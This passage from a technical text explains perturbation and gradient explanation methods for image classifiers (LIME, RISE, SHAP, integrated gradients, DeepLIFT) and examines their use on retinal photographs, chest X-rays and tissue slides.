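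Later accounts sometimes omit that the flaw was deliberate. *Analysis of Explainers of Black Box Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (Buhrmester, Münch and Arens, 2019) lists the snow classifier among supposedly good models that turned out to have learned a bias in their training images. Readers could mistake the example for evidence of how networks go wrong in practice.

### How LIME works

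The explanations came from LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME needs no access to the inside of a classifier, only the scores it gives to submitted images. It first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels that look alike. It then makes many copies of the image, greys out a random number of randomly chosen superpixels in each, and records the classifier's probability for the class in question. Finally, it fits a linear model to these probabilities, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each superpixel's coefficient is its attribution.

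If $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that marks which superpixels a copy keeps, $z$ is the copy itself, $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability and $g$ is the linear model, then LIME looks for

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\;\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ measures the distance between a copy and the original image $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term $\Omega(g)$ limits the explanation to $K$ superpixels because it is infinite for any explanation that uses more. Trying every set of $K$ superpixels would take too long, so LIME picks them with lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

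In one example, Inception's top three classes for a photograph were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). The guitar was acoustic, but LIME's explanation for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. Each such explanation took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that if a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no selection of superpixels can explain the prediction, because the tone covers the whole image. A linear model may also fit poorly even close to the original image, although the size of the error shows when this has happened.

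### Other ways to remove part of an image

Occlusion is older and simpler than LIME. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. A single square can miss duplicated evidence. If there is snow on both sides of a wolf, covering either side alone may barely change the score, so neither side appears to matter. LIME is better suited to such cases because it removes many regions at once.

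A grey square is also a thing in its own right, and the network may react to it. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, tried instead to work out what the network would predict if it did not know what was in a patch $w$. Their method, prediction difference analysis, averages the prediction over plausible contents for the patch, given the rest of the image:

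$$p(c\mid x_{\setminus w})=\sum_{x_w}p(x_w\mid x_{\setminus w})\,p(c\mid x_{\setminus w},x_w)$$

In practice, the method drew ten samples for each 10 by 10 patch from a normal distribution that depended on the surrounding pixels. The attribution is the drop in the base-2 logarithm of the odds, $p/(1-p)$. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the odds fall from 4 to 1 and the patch gets a value of 2. Negative values are evidence against the class. In a picture of a cockatoo, the face counted for "cockatoo" and parts of the body counted against it, probably because they resembled a white wolf, the network's second-ranked class. The method is slow, taking 20 minutes per image with AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and 70 minutes with the larger VGG network.

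Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, searched for the most damaging deletion directly. Their mask $m$ has a value for each pixel, from 1 (leave it alone) to 0 (delete it), and the aim is to lower the class score $f_c$ while deleting as little as possible:

$$m^*=\arg\min_{m}\;\lambda\,\|1-m\|_1+f_c\big(\Phi(x_0;m)\big)$$

$\Phi(x_0;m)$ is the image $x_0$ after the deletion, usually by blurring, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for deleting more. The search follows the gradient for 300 steps, so despite the title it needs more than the model's outputs. Early versions produced masks that fooled the network instead of removing evidence. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another left a pole in place but added sharp marks in the sky. Fong and Vedaldi reduced these artifacts with a coarse 28 by 28 mask, a penalty on abrupt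 changes in the mask, and small random shifts of the image.

For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the prediction, and the training photographs for the class seemed to contain more spoons than jars. This is the same kind of mistake as the snow, but here nobody introduced the bias deliberately.

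### Random masks and the deletion and insertion scores

RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, works from the model's outputs alone and does not use superpixels. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, start with a 7 by 7 grid and switch each cell on or off with equal probability. They enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shift it by a random amount and multiply the image by it, which darkens the cells that are off. With $N$ such masks $M_i$, the attribution of pixel $u$ in image $I$ is

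$$S(u)\approx\frac{1}{N\;\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(u)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value. Apart from the smoothing, this is the average score over the masked images in which the pixel stayed visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. When a network found a cow in a photograph of sheep, RISE traced the answer to the one black sheep.

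Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed two scores for comparing heatmaps. The deletion score works like pixel flipping but measures the area under the class probability curve, so lower is better. The insertion score starts from a blurred image and restores pixels from most to least important, so higher is better. The table gives the results on ImageNet photographs for ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network.

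| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE did best, but it used 8,000 masks per image, while LIME used 1,000 samples. Some of its heatmaps were still noisy, especially when an image contained objects of different sizes. The scores also depend on how the test removes pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues observed that restoring an oval region onto a plain background might lead the network to predict a balloon, so they used a blurred background for insertion. For deletion they kept a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

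### Shapley values and SHAP

When two regions work together, it isn't obvious how to divide the credit between them. Suppose an image has regions A and B, and the classifier's score is 0.1 with neither visible, 0.5 with only A, 0.3 with only B and 0.9 with both. Adding A first raises the score by 0.4, and adding B then raises it by another 0.4. In the other order, B adds 0.2 and A adds 0.6. The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on games with several players, averages over the possible orders. A receives (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5 and B receives (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. For any set of regions $F$, the formula is

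$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

The other methods divide the same four scores differently. For LIME, the table assumes a weight of 1 for the full image, 0.5 for each image with one region and 0.25 for the empty image, with no limit on the number of regions.

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Occlusion | 0.6 | 0.4 |
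| LIME | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| RISE | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The occlusion values add up to 1.0, although the score rose by only 0.8, because 0.2 of the rise appears only when both regions are visible and occlusion counts it in full for each. LIME's linear model predicts a score of 0.88 for the full image, not 0.9. RISE gives every region a high value. Even a third region with no effect would get 0.45, the average of the four scores, so a RISE heatmap is only useful for comparing pixels with each other.

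Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued for preferring the Shapley values. They pointed out that LIME, relevance propagation and several other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, and that only the Shapley values satisfy three properties such a sum should have. The contributions, plus a base value for the empty input, should add up to the model's output. A missing feature should receive zero attribution. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its attribution should not fall.

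They named their version SHAP. It can use the same regression as LIME, provided that there is no limit on the number of regions and the weights are

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of regions and $|z'|$ is the number that a copy keeps. With four regions, a copy that keeps one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a copy that keeps two gets 0.125. The full and empty images get infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match them exactly. LIME, in contrast, gives little weight to a copy with only one region left, because it looks so unlike the original.

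Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the score for every combination of regions, and 50 superpixels have about a quadrillion combinations. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that this calculation is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. SHAP estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

Lundberg and Lee also compared their values with people's judgments. In one puzzle, three men win $5 because the best of them answered five questions correctly, while the others answered four and none. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, and people's answers agreed with SHAP much better than with the rival methods. This suggests that people find the division fair, but it is weak evidence about image classifiers, where the aim is to describe what a network computed.

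### What each method costs

The next table compares the methods at the settings researchers used for images of about 224 by 224 pixels, except for the SHAP figure, which comes from a test on small pictures of digits. The counts for occlusion and prediction difference analysis follow from the patch and step sizes.

| Method | Access needed | Evaluations per image | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Outputs | 441 to 4,356 | Squares of 64 or 29 pixels, in steps of 8 or 3 |
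| Prediction difference analysis | Outputs, plus a model of image patches | About 460,000 | Overlapping 10-pixel patches |
| Learned masks | Gradients | 300, each with a backward pass | 28 by 28 grid |
| LIME | Outputs | 1,000 by default | About 50 superpixels |
| RISE | Outputs | 4,000 to 8,000 | Shifted 7 by 7 grid, smoothed |
| SHAP | Outputs | 50,000 | Any regions the user chooses |

By comparison, relevance propagation and the plain gradient need one forward and one backward pass. LIME and RISE need more evaluations, but they work on any model that accepts an image and returns a score, whatever its design and even if its owner keeps the weights private.

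### Images unlike anything in the training data

The main objection to all these methods, which also applies to pixel flipping, is that the score may fall because the altered picture looks strange, not because evidence is missing. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives an example. A network gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832 for the correct class. Hiding part of the car behind a grey square reduced this to 0.391. Greying out patches of the background, with the car still there, reduced it to 0.003. This larger drop is more likely due to the strange appearance of the grey patchwork than to the network recognising freight cars mostly by their background.

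The theorem behind SHAP doesn't help with this, because it applies only after someone has defined what removing a region means. SHAP's own definition averages the score over what the missing region might have contained, given the rest of the image. To make this practical, Lundberg and Lee usually assume that the region is independent of the rest, which is false for neighbouring pixels.

Blurring looks more natural than a grey patch but often removes too little. Agarwal and Nguyen filled in the bird's outline in 1,000 photographs in four different ways and checked how often a classifier still named the bird correctly.

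| Filling | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Noise lowered the figure the most, but it also makes the least natural pictures, so the drop has the same two possible causes as before. The generated backgrounds came from an inpainter, a network trained to complete images with missing parts. They lowered the figure nearly as much as noise did and still looked like photographs.

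Chang, Creager and colleagues had already built an inpainter into a method called FIDO (*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, 2018). FIDO learns the probability of keeping each pixel and looks for the smallest region that preserves the class when the inpainter replaces everything else. This takes about a minute per image on one graphics card. Chang and colleagues tried six ways of filling in the replaced pixels, and the strongest inpainter left the least of the heatmap outside the box around the object. That is a questionable measure of success, since an accurate heatmap for the snow classifier would lie mostly outside the box. FIDO also needed to remove fewer pixels than the other methods to lower the class score, but Chang and colleagues acknowledged that this test filled the removed pixels with the same inpainter FIDO uses.

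Agarwal and Nguyen found that when FIDO's inpainter had to fill in the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks. They used the inpainter to replace the object instead, which is closer to what it was trained to do, and added this step to occlusion, LIME and a simplified form of the learned masks. By their measures, the new heatmaps were at least as accurate as the old ones and depended less on the settings. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) argues that inpainters constrain the result too much and proposes filling the gaps with knockoffs, artificial values that imitate the statistics of the original features.

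The husky study illustrates a deeper problem with realistic filling. If a method removes a patch of snow and uses an inpainter to complete the picture, the inpainter will fill the gap with more snow, because snow surrounds it. The score will hardly change, so the snow will appear not to matter. Zintgraf and colleagues say that their method gives less weight to pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. They treat this as an advantage, but it could be a serious drawback when looking for a spurious cue in the background. Grey patches would reveal the effect of the snow, but would also produce false alarms like the freight car. Neither choice is right for every purpose, so it makes sense to try more than one filling and to distrust a result that appears with only one of them.

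### Unstable and misleading explanations

Two runs of LIME on the same image can also give different explanations. Each run draws a new random sample, and 1,000 copies cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of 50 superpixels. When several superpixels have similar effects, chance may decide which of them make the final list. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights the samples by proximity, but they did not measure this. Their argument isn't convincing, because weighting reduces the effective number of samples, which by itself makes the estimate noisier.

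More samples reduce the variation between runs but do not remove the effect of LIME's other settings. Lundberg and Lee repeated their estimates 200 times at each sample size on two decision trees and found that LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values. Fixing the random seed gives the same picture every time, which hides the variation between runs.

A dishonest developer can also exploit the unnatural inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that use a biased rule on real data and a harmless rule on anything that looks like an altered copy. LIME and SHAP base their explanations mainly on altered copies, so the explanations show the harmless rule. The demonstration used tables of personal data, such as criminal records, not photographs. The same trick should work on images, because a grey superpixel is easy to detect.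 This matters most when an outside auditor has to rely on a model's outputs.

Perturbation methods are still in use, and researchers have applied them to much besides photographs, including newsgroup posts and frames from Atari games. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) includes RISE in its review of methods for object detectors, mainly because it works with any model. The review also describes RISE's heatmaps as free of noise, which Petsiuk and colleagues never claimed. The two main weaknesses of perturbation methods remain open problems. *SHLIME* (2025) is a recent attempt to defend LIME and SHAP against the attack by Slack and colleagues, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists unnatural inputs among the main failures of masking methods.

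## Retinal photographs and chest X-rays: gradient explanations in medicine

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Doctors screen for this condition, diabetic retinopathy, by photographing the back of the eye and looking for lesions such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels), haemorrhages and exudates (deposits leaked from the vessels). In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues at Google published a convolutional network that could do this screening. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Deep Learning in Eye Diseases*, they trained it on 128,175 photographs. *Current status and future trends of clinical diagnoses via image-based deep learning* reports that the network detected 90.3 per cent of the cases that needed referral in one test set and 87.0 per cent in another, and correctly cleared 98.1 and 98.5 per cent of the rest.

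A doctor who disagrees with the network has little information for resolving the disagreement without knowing which lesions the network used. Covering parts of the photograph to find out is risky, because a dark patch on a retina may itself look like a haemorrhage. The gradient can be computed without covering anything, but it can miss the lesions that matter most.

### When the score has levelled off

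A few haemorrhages may be enough to push a network's score for severe disease close to its maximum, where it levels off. Making one haemorrhage slightly fainter then barely changes the score, so the gradient is close to zero even at the haemorrhages that produced the score.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reduced the problem to a network with one input and one rectified unit:

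$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient heatmap would assign no importance to $x$, the only input.

Gradient times input, which multiplies the gradient by the input, does not help here because 2 times 0 is still 0. It does work for the earlier example of $5x_1+0.1x_2$ with inputs 0 and 100, where the squared gradient gave almost all the relevance to $x_1$, which contributed nothing. Gradient times input gives the correct values, 0 and 10, because the function is linear and its gradient is therefore the same everywhere.

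Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a requirement, called sensitivity, that rules out this failure. If the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the network gives them different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation all violate this requirement.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along the path from a baseline to the input. For a photograph and a black baseline, it computes the gradient for a series of copies that gradually brighten from black to the original.

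The formula follows from ordinary calculus. Let $x$ be the input, $x'$ the baseline and $F$ the network's output. A point on the straight line between them is $x'+\alpha(x-x')$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output changes along this line at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)$$

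Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $F(x)-F(x')$, the total change in the output. The right side is a sum with one term for each input feature, and the integral of each term is that feature's attribution:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The attributions therefore add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness. Sensitivity follows from it, because if only one feature differs, that feature must account for the whole change. In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying by $x-x'=2$ gives an attribution of 1, which equals the difference between the outputs.

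A computer replaces the integral with an average over $m$ steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)\approx(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big(x'+\frac{k}{m}(x-x')\Big)$$

In the example, 5 steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5 per cent. They advised developers to check that the attributions add up to the change in the output, and to use more steps if they don't. The method is slower than a single gradient but much faster than most of the perturbation methods in the previous case.

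Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argued from axioms because they could think of no test, including pixel flipping, that would show whether a fault came from the heatmap, the network or the altered images. Besides sensitivity and completeness, they required implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same attributions, however they are built.

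Attributions computed along any path from the baseline to the input satisfy all three axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. If averaging over several paths is allowed, the Shapley value also qualifies, and it can give a different answer. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds further sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies, but someone who prefers the Shapley answer can reject one of the axioms.

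### DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad and methods that coincide

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, also compares the input with a baseline but needs only one backward pass. It runs both through the network and records the activation of every unit. On the way back, it replaces the gradient of each rectification with the slope between the two recorded points:

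$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z')}{z-z'}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the sums that enter the unit for the input and for the baseline. In the one-input example, the sum goes from 1 to −1 and the rectified value from 1 to 0, so the slope is 0.5. Multiplying this slope by the two weights of −1 and by the change of 2 in the input gives 1, the same result as integrated gradients.

These large steps have a cost, because the chain rule does not hold for them in general. Sundararajan and colleagues showed this with two small networks that always give the same output:

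$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),\qquad g=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

For $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, both outputs are 1. The table shows the attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$, with zero as the baseline where a method needs one.

| Method | Network $f$ | Network $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
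| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Relevance propagation, plain rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

Gradient times input gives the same values for both networks, but they add up to 2 when the output is 1. DeepLIFT and relevance propagation give values that add up to the output, but they divide it differently depending on where the network subtracts the 1. This difference is a fault if the aim is to explain how the output depends on the input. It matters less to someone who wants to know how a particular network arrives at its output, since the two networks calculate it differently.

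SmoothGrad deals with noise in gradient heatmaps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to many copies of an image and average the gradients:

$$\hat{M}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x+\eta_j),\qquad \eta_j\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

This partly answers Lipton's concern that a gradient map may look different after a tiny change to the image. It does little when the score has levelled off. In the one-input example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 would move fewer than one copy in 2,000 from $x=2$ to below $x=1$, where the score still changes, so the average gradient would remain almost zero.

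Several of these methods are sometimes equivalent. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) shows when. The simplest case is a network of rectified units without biases. Doubling all its inputs doubles the sum in every unit, so the same units stay active and the gradient does not change. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from a zero baseline to the input, and integrated gradients reduce to gradient times input. DeepLIFT gives the same result because all activations at the baseline are zero, which makes its slopes 1 for active units and 0 for the rest. The plain rule of relevance propagation also gives this result. For the unit in the horse case with contributions of 3, 1 and −2, all four methods give 3, 1 and −2.

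The table shows that biases remove most of this agreement. But when a network has few or small biases, similar heatmaps from several of these methods may come from the same calculation, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

### The choice of baseline input

Integrated gradients multiply each pixel's average gradient by $x_i-x'_i$, its difference from the baseline, so a pixel with the same value as the baseline always gets zero attribution, however the network uses it. With a black baseline, black pixels never get any attribution, which is awkward for retinal photographs, where haemorrhages and microaneurysms are darker than the tissue around them.

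Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline for the retinopathy network. In their example, the attributions were concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, and were negative inside each lesion and positive around its edge. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of the lesion. That may be right, but the baseline could produce the same pattern. A hypothetical detector could respond to a dark spot by subtracting the spot's brightness, $s$, from that of its surroundings, $b$, so that $F=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-s)$. With $b=0.6$ and $s=0.1$, the output is 0.5.

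| Baseline | Attribution of surroundings | Attribution of spot |
|---|---|---|
| Black (both 0) | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| White (both 1) | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Plain tissue (both 0.6) | 0 | 0.5 |

Each of the three rows adds up to 0.5 and satisfies the axioms. The black baseline gives a negative spot with a positive surround, even though this detector does not specifically respond to boundaries. The plain tissue baseline gives the answer a doctor would probably expect, because the relevant comparison for a haemorrhage is a retina without one.

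Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that contains no signal and has a score near zero. They noted that a black image and random noise both meet this description, but preferred black because it could give cleaner pictures of edges. Averaging over many baselines, such as other photographs from the data set, avoids depending on one colour, but the result then depends on which photographs are included. The axioms do not determine which baseline to use, a problem much like choosing how to fill a deleted region in the husky case.

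### Do heatmaps help eye doctors?

Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, tested the heatmaps on the doctors they were meant to help. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 retinal photographs from 1,612 patients with diabetes. Five were general ophthalmologists, four were retina specialists and one was a fellow training to be a retina specialist. They worked under three conditions: without help, with a chart of the network's predicted grades, and with both the chart and a heatmap from integrated gradients. The researchers compared their grades with reference grades that a panel of specialists had settled by discussion.

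The table gives the average results for detecting moderate or worse disease. Sensitivity is the share of these cases that the readers detected, and specificity is the share of the other cases that they correctly cleared.

| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Grades only | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Grades plus heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Most of the benefit came from the grades. Adding the heatmap raised sensitivity by 1.2 percentage points and lowered specificity by 0.6 points, and both differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they were real, a screening programme in which one patient in ten had moderate or worse disease would find about one more case per 1,000 patients and have about five more false alarms.

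On the full five-grade scale, grades plus heatmaps made readers significantly more accurate for patients with retinopathy and significantly less accurate for patients without it, both in the statistical sense. Accuracy probably fell for patients without retinopathy because a heatmap usually highlights something even in a healthy eye, and a doctor may take the highlighted spot for a lesion. Sayres and colleagues concluded that in most cases the heatmap with grades was only as effective as the grades alone. The study had no condition with a meaningless heatmap, so it can't show whether the gain in diseased eyes came from the content of the heatmaps or from readers looking harder.

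Both kinds of assistance made the readers more confident but slower, although they sped up with experience, most sharply when using heatmaps. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that, with assistance, general ophthalmologists matched the network's accuracy and retina specialists began to exceed it. All ten readers were eye doctors, but a co-author quoted in Ophthalmology 360's *More on Deep Learning Algorithms to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* expects that optometrists and other kinds of doctor will also use such systems and will need different levels of assistance.

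Some accounts of the study are more favourable to heatmaps than its results are. Sayres and Krause (2018), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, presented the study on Google's research blog as a way to make the model more transparent. They described two eyes. In the first, two of three unassisted doctors missed sight-threatening disease, while all three who saw the network's predictions caught it. In the second, which had moderate retinopathy, two of three unassisted doctors saw no disease. The network also favoured "no disease" but gave some probability to "moderate", and all three doctors who saw this chose the right grade. Both examples show doctors doing better with the network's help, but these doctors saw only its predicted grades, without a heatmap. A later review, *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, states that adding heatmaps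 to predictions increased accuracy compared with predictions alone, but the study's published summary does not support this claim.

### Pneumonia and the hospital behind the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a spurious cue that is harder to see than a copyright tag. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Radiology reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2 per cent of the NIH images and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, used for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, and the labelling there also counted cases where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

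They trained the same kind of convolutional network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana test |
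|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The combined test is easier because a network can do well on it by recognising the hospital. When Zech and colleagues ranked the images by hospital alone, they got an AUC of 0.861. The network trained on both hospitals still had the highest AUC in Indiana, so pooling the data did not obviously make it worse, but its AUC there was much lower than on the combined test. The Indiana figures are also the least certain, because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

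A separate network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right for 99.95 per cent of NIH images, 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai images and 95.6 per cent of Indiana images. Another network distinguished emergency department images from inpatient images at Mount Sinai with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images were also stored with inverted colours, which the researchers discovered only when they looked through the images afterwards.

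Zech and colleagues used class activation maps, coarse heatmaps that the next section explains, to find out which parts of an image identified it as coming from NIH. The maps highlighted the corners, and in particular the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. But each map divided the image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95 per cent confidence. Covering the token, the test that worked for the copyright tag, would therefore leave plenty of other clues. Zech and colleagues suspected subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images. A heatmap can show that such a cue is spread over the image, but a viewer could not tell from it what the cue was.

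These heatmaps came from the network that identified hospitals, so they do not show that the pneumonia network used the tokens. Zech and colleagues got better evidence from an experiment without heatmaps. They put together five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

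| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on the two hospitals together | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it tended to do on images from elsewhere. When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, the network did almost equally well on both sets of images. This is strong evidence that the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a cue, because the researchers changed only how well the hospital predicted the diagnosis.

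Testing at another hospital will not expose every such cue. Many NIH images of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, show the chest tube used to treat it. A network that detects the tube could score well at any hospital where such images are common and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

### Three biases in tissue slides

Microscope slides of tissue have similar problems. Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, trained networks to recognise tumours of the skin, breast and lung in small patches of slides. They explained the predictions with relevance propagation, using the epsilon rule for the last layer and the alpha-beta rule below it. The team included several of the method's inventors. They deliberately made three mistakes in assembling training data to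 see whether heatmaps could reveal them.

The first was a labelling bias that affected every patch in a set of 2,116 breast tissue patches, because each label described only the cell at the centre. The network learned to concentrate on the centre and sometimes missed cancer cells elsewhere. The heatmaps revealed this, but the test results did not, because the test patches were labelled the same way. Training on randomly placed crops spread the relevance more evenly and raised the AUC by about 5 per cent.

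For the second bias, they placed a coloured square of 5 by 5 pixels in the corner of every cancer patch. Its colour was close to that of the stained tissue, so it was hardly visible in some patches. The network reached a test accuracy of 100 per cent, and its heatmaps highlighted the square. Each patch was 200 pixels wide, so a heatmap with only a few cells on each side could show that something in the corner mattered but would probably be too coarse to show exactly what.

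The third was a gap in the training data. The researchers left out patches of necrosis, or dead tissue, which is common on slides but irrelevant to telling cancer cells from healthy ones. The network trained without these patches treated large parts of the necrotic areas as evidence for cancer, while a network trained with them did not. This mistake is easy to make because leaving out irrelevant tissue seems reasonable.

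Hägele and colleagues argue that one affected patch can be enough to reveal a bias, whereas detecting it from an error rate would require a new labelled test set. That is an advantage, but in their tests they knew what to look for. The square in the corner is about as easy to recognise as the snow behind the wolves. None of the three tests involved a bias as diffuse as the signature of a hospital's X-ray equipment.

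### Heatmaps against doctors' outlines

Hägele and colleagues also measured whether the relevance fell on cancer cells. A pathologist marked 8,486 cells by hand, and for all three kinds of tumour the heatmaps picked out the cancer cells much better than random heatmaps did. The skin tumour network did worst because it gave small amounts of positive relevance to lymphocytes, immune cells that often gather in tumours. This weakness was not visible in the results for whole patches.

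Results on chest X-rays were less encouraging. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heatmap methods, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and relevance propagation, with radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of abnormality. A separate group of radiologists provided a human benchmark. Grad-CAM, a form of class activation map, generally did best, but all seven methods were significantly worse than this second group. The gap between Grad-CAM and the human benchmark was largest for small or complex-shaped abnormalities.

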